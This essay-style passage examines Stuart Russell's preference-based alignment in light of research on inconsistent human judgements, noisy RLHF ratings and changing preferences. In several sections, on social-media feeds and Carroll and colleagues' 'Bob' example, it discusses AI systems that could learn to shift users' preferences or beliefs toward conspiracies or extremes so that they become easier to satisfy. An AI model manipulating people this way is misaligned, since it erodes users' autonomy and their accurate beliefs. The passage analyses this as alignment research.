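The classic evidence of conflicting judgements is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler described a simple version in 1990. One bet gives an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and the other a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. When researchers asked people which bet they would rather play, 71% chose the safer one. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% priced the riskier one higher. So at least 38% ranked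 the bets one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing, minutes apart and with the odds and prizes in front of them.

Robbie could treat one of the answers as an error. Perhaps people who have to name a sum of money focus too much on the $40, in which case the choice shows what they really prefer. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this kind of correction in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They say that economists who correct people's choices for bias imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and try to work out what it would choose. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists.

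A cafeteria where people tend to take whichever dessert is at the front illustrates their point. Suppose a customer has perfect attention, memory and self-control, and knows everything about the cake and the fruit, but still finds the cake more tempting when it is in front. She has made no error of reasoning, so removing errors won't reveal which dessert she prefers regardless of the display.

This is a stronger challenge to Russell than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show that Robbie can't identify the right θ without extra assumptions. Infante and colleagues suggest that, for some choices, even perfect knowledge of Harriet's mind would not yield a right θ. But this doesn't mean that people have no stable preferences. The two bets have similar average payoffs (about $3.56 and $4.44), and cake and fruit are both pleasant. Hardly anyone would switch from preferring dinner to preferring a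 beating because the choice was worded differently. The objection applies most strongly to close or unfamiliar choices and to those involving several kinds of value.

### Inconsistent answers in feedback on AI

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs. If people construct some of those judgements on the spot, the model learns from how the question was worded and when it was asked, as well as from what people value.

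Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses from 0 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought lay behind them:

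- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The rater probably had no preference to report. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences (14).** The rater could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. One gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced or evasive.
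- **Measurement artifacts (4).** The rater seems to have misread the task or the response, for example by giving 47 and 1 to a chatbot that had merely repeated the prompt.
- **A genuine but unsettled preference (1).** The rater gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political opinion.

These numbers don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. They also sorted the cases by their own interpretation. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries under non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies here, because a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

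The effect on the totals is easier to interpret. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This inconsistency pulled the results towards leniency, whereas a noisily optimal person's errors would largely average out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better model.

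People may answer more carefully when a question is serious. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

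When asked the same question repeatedly, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient and less consistent when the considerations conflicted. Those harder choices are also where someone would most want a machine's help. For models trained on each person's own answers, error rates were about 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable.

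Many participants also came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They may have been tired and taken a short cut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

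### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues propose a larger change in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them from deeper values, which may conflict and have no common scale on which to compare them. In their view, an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

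This clearly helps when Harriet's judgements conflict. A medical assistant could follow a norm of informed consent by explaining that a longer colonoscopy would hurt for longer but probably leave a better memory, then letting her choose. It wouldn't have to decide whether her experiencing or her remembering self is the real Harriet. Her answer might still depend on how the assistant explained the choice, but the norm could also set standards for a fair explanation.

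Russell could respond that norms are useful because people prefer living under them, so an assistance game already accounts for norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would deny that this preference is any more settled than the others. Their proposal also relies on people's judgements earlier, when someone has to write the norms. Anyone writing a norm for allocating kidneys would have to weigh a patient's children against years on the waiting list, and Keswani and colleagues found that people change their answers most often when such considerations conflict. Unlike a person rating chatbot replies one at a time, a public body could at least debate the question, give its reasons and write down one answer.

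## Ulysses and the social-media feed: a person whose preferences change

Even if a public body settles on a norm today, the people who live under it may come to want something else. Russell's example (p. 240) is ancient Rome, whose people enjoyed watching gladiators kill each other. Future generations may find today's attitudes to animals as repulsive as we find those fights. Individuals change too, as family, employers, governments and the media influence them. Russell adds that a useful machine can't avoid changing people's preferences, because it changes what they experience.

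### Learning what one wants, and coming to want something else

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. If Harriet tastes durian and finds that she loves it, she has learned about her own preferences, which is an update. Preference change happens when she comes to want something different for any other reason. Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery.

An update improves Harriet's knowledge of θ without changing it, whereas a change alters θ itself, which the original assistance game holds fixed. Robbie may not be able to tell them apart, because both can lead to the same behavior. If Harriet resigns from her job after a retreat, she may have discovered what she always wanted, or the retreat may have changed what she wants. If she had no settled preference before the retreat, it is unclear whether either description fits.

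### Which Harriet should decide?

In the Greek legend, the Sirens' song lures sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. He clearly wants them to follow the preferences he has before the song starts.

Russell's medical example is harder. People's preferences about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. If Harriet refuses a ventilator in advance while healthy, then asks for one when she is ill and thinking clearly, few doctors would hold her to her earlier refusal the way Ulysses's crew held him to his earlier orders.

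Richard Pettigrew's general answer is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight (summarised in Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*). This seems sensible, but the result depends on the weights, and Ulysses and Harriet seem to need different ones.

Russell thinks machines should serve the current preferences of people now living (p. 241). In note 47 he imagines the people of 2019 building machines that would still enforce 2019 preferences in 2099. He compares this to a constitution that forbids amendments. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override those preferences after suitable deliberation, since they and their descendants have to live with the results.

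This is persuasive for 2099, but the rule gives the wrong answer at the mast, because Ulysses's current preference, as he listens to the song, is to be free. Russell could reply that the song overwhelms Ulysses's self-control without changing how he ranks whole lives. His struggles would then be mistakes, like Lee Sedol's losing moves. But Robbie would have to distinguish temptation from a real change of preference, which he can't do from behaviour alone. The condition about deliberation is also inadequate. If machines have spent eighty years shaping the people who deliberate, they have partly shaped the verdict as well.

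A machine can also hold people back while trying to keep up with them. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a person's values move at rate w towards whatever suits current conditions. Her assistant pulls them, with strength α, towards its own picture of her values, which it updates at rate λ. If conditions shift by v at every step, and one leaves out social influence and random exploration, their equations imply that she ends up trailing behind by

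(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant, she would trail by v / w. With it, she trails three times as far when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. The model assumes, but doesn't test, that assistants pull people towards their past selves. Still, the result shows how lock-in could happen without anyone choosing it.

Russell also asks why anyone would choose to change their preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, then having the experience would lead her to choose B, the option she now likes less. He sees no obvious rational basis for doing this, although people do go to university or have children knowing that their priorities may change.

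### Why a machine might change people

A machine rewarded for satisfying people can change the world to suit their preferences, or it can change what they prefer. Russell thinks such a machine would modify people deliberately, because this makes them easier to satisfy (p. 243). His example is the social-media feed, where an algorithm that maximises clicks does better with users whose clicks it can predict. In chapter 1 he suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The algorithm could therefore learn to make people more extreme without any representation of what politics is.

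This is a hypothesis, although Russell later describes feeds as having already caused such changes. For it to be true, feeds must change people, the changed people must be easier to satisfy, and the algorithm must have learned to change them for that reason. The experiments mostly test whether feeds change people at all. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which altering the feed shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm had learned to produce these effects.

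Evidence on chatbots suggests that slow, covert influence is harder than many people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

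The large effect fits other evidence that AI is very persuasive when people engage with it, such as the finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But chatbots can't force people to talk to them, so Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

The small effect is evidence against the idea that any persistent system can easily change its users. It is weaker evidence against Russell's hypothesis, because this chatbot had one assigned position and could promote it only when the topic came up. A feed chooses the topics, and its algorithm can try many kinds of influence and keep whatever produces clicks.

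Opinions also differ from preferences in Russell's sense. Harriet might stop supporting a higher minimum wage because someone convinces her that it would cost poor people their jobs. She still wants poor people to be better off, so her ranking of possible futures may be the same as before. Neither a 21-point shift in opinion nor a 1-point shift in attitudes to a policy after eight weeks with a chatbot therefore shows whether people's preferences changed.

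### Bob and the conspiracy videos

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies what happens when an AI system's actions can alter θ. In this paper, θ is broader than Russell's "preference" and covers anything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including beliefs and emotions. At each step, the system's action may change both the world and θ.

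In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His reward depends on which Bob is judging:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reward at each step, as judged by Bob at that step. The first exposure to conspiracy content gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so H steps of it total 100H − 200. Doing nothing totals 10H. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone gives the higher total, 20 against 0. Over three steps, influencing him gives the higher total, 100 against 30, and over ten steps the gap grows to 800 against 100.

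Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't remove every incentive to influence people. A short-sighted system still has reason to serve clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust.

Real people may not dislike the first exposure as much as Bob does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. People who heard it argue for the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than people who heard it argue against, which is worrying for any system that learns from users' ratings. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model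 to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table shows what the AI should do for Bob and Derek under four of them. Derek is a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

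| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show conspiracy content | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracy content | Push him into poetry until the last step |
| Better by every self's lights | Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

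Recommender systems resemble the real-time objective because they count each click as the user makes it. Standard RLHF is more like the final objective, since people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade them. The final objective rewards influencing Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob looks back with his changed preferences and is pleased.

The initial objective seems to suit Russell's view that preferences rank whole lives, since natural Bob's objection would then cover every year he might spend as a conspiracy theorist. But if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same objective would keep him one. It can also recommend changing someone's preferences, as in Derek's case. The ambitious Derek ranks highest a life that he will come to hate, and the system would keep encouraging him to pursue it anyway.

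The last objective permits only policies that every self considers at least as good as doing nothing. It then picks one for which no other permitted policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Natural Bob rejects every exposure, so the system does nothing. This objective is safe but would rule out a lot of useful help, since a single possible self can veto it.

Someone could defend the real-time objective by saying that natural Bob's −100 should be far lower if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own number, and each would keep changing his number to outweigh the other's forever.

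They also use the same numbers from Bob's case for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She hates it when her AI trainer nudges her to exercise, but when she has energy, she wants it to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana to exercise. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both.

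They find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suspect that no single correct definition of the best action exists when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues score each round by the person's preferences in that round, which is the real-time objective. That objective is harmless in their setting because their guarantees require the path of θ to be set in advance, so nothing the assistant does can turn natural Bob into influenced Bob.

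### Judging the process instead of the direction

Russell tentatively proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about which processes may change their preferences. He refers to processes rather than changes because a person who wants a particular change may already have the preference she wants to acquire. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it. She lacks the self-control to act on that preference, and a machine can help her do so without changing what she prefers.

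Russell calls some processes preference-neutral, meaning that one doesn't expect them to push one's preferences in any particular direction. His examples are travelling widely, joining a community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone to think. Such processes also answer his puzzle about choosing to change one's preferences. Harriet has no reason to undergo something that she knows will make her prefer B, but she may reasonably spend a year abroad if she expects to be better off afterwards without knowing how, much as a scientist runs an experiment without knowing the result.

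Russell doubts that nudges meet this standard. A nudge arranges a choice so that people choose "better", for example by saving more for retirement. If they keep saving after the nudge is gone, either their preferences or the way they act on them has changed. And whoever designed the nudge had already decided what a better life is. Russell would rather give people aids that show the long-term consequences of their decisions.

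He gives no formula for neutrality. One possible reading, which is not in the book, describes Harriet by the weights she places on different goods and calls a process neutral if, for every good,

expected future weight = present weight.

Suppose she places a weight of 0.6 on work and 0.4 on family. A year abroad that is equally likely to leave her weight on work at 0.8 or 0.4 is neutral, because the average is still 0.6, but a feed that reliably moves it to 0.7 is not, because it raises the average. Rational beliefs follow the same rule, since the belief a person expects to hold, on average, after seeing new evidence should equal the one she holds now. The formula therefore fits Russell's comparison with an experiment.

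The formula rules out steering, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Suppose Robbie can give Harriet a life that rates 10 for work and 0 for family, or the reverse. With her present weights, the first life scores 6 and the second 4. Suppose also that a process has a 60% chance of making her care only about work and a 40% chance of making her care only about family. Her average weights stay the same, so the process is neutral. But whichever way she changes, Robbie can then give her a life that she scores at 10. Judged by her present weights, this gamble is worth only 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, less than the 6 she gets if he leaves her as she is.

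That is uncomfortably close to Russell's account of the feed, which benefits from making people more extreme in any direction. Whether the process helps Harriet depends on the distinction between update and change. If the process revealed what she had valued all along, 10 is the right figure, and she has gained by learning about herself, as she would by tasting durian. If it changed what she values, Robbie has only made her easier to please. Russell notes that few people expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head, and he doesn't claim that neutrality is the whole test. It can't be, because it doesn't separate these two cases.

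The result also depends on whose forecast goes into the formula. Harriet may have no idea how a month of videos will change her preferences, while the company that runs the feed can predict the change quite well. A process that counts as neutral under her forecast could therefore still count as steering under the company's.

### Who chooses the acceptable processes?

Kanwal and Tran make governing preference change the aim of alignment. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so a system should improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They propose five:

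- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set someone's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
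- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits could separate cases that look identical in Carroll and colleagues' mathematics. Epistemic integrity rules out feeding Bob false conspiracy theories but allows a trainer to nudge Diana. Reflective endorsement rules out pushing Derek into a life he will hate. On its own, though, reflective endorsement would let a system produce the approval that the limit requires, as with influenced Bob, so preventing this depends heavily on the other limits. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these quantities and how strict each limit should be.

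Researchers chose these limits, which they call meta-preferences, whereas Russell wants machines to learn Harriet's own meta-preferences. She may not have any that are definite enough for a machine to learn. Most people have never considered how quickly an assistant should be allowed to change their political priorities, and if asked, they might make up an answer on the spot. A person's meta-preferences can also conflict. For example, Harriet might want both to keep an open mind about religion and to be sure of keeping her faith.

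Meta-preferences can change too, and a machine may change them. Influenced Bob wants the system to show him conspiracies even if he stops believing in them, so his view of acceptable influence has changed too. A system could instead follow the meta-preferences he had before he used it, as Ulysses's crew followed his earlier orders. That would protect him from the feed, but it might also stop him from changing his mind for good reasons. Requiring his approval for changes to his meta-preferences moves the problem up a level, because a machine could influence that approval too.

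Russell acknowledges that people also disagree about which processes are neutral. He suggests that every high-school student might live for a few months in at least two other cultures. Some parents would call this broadening, while others would expect it, perhaps rightly, to weaken their children's attachment to their religion or country. He also considers reforms that would make people more altruistic and less envious, perhaps with machines' help. He finds this tempting but urges "extreme caution". Such reforms would openly push preferences in a chosen direction, so their supporters could not defend them as neutral. They would have to argue that altruism is better, to people whose moral answers may change from week to week.
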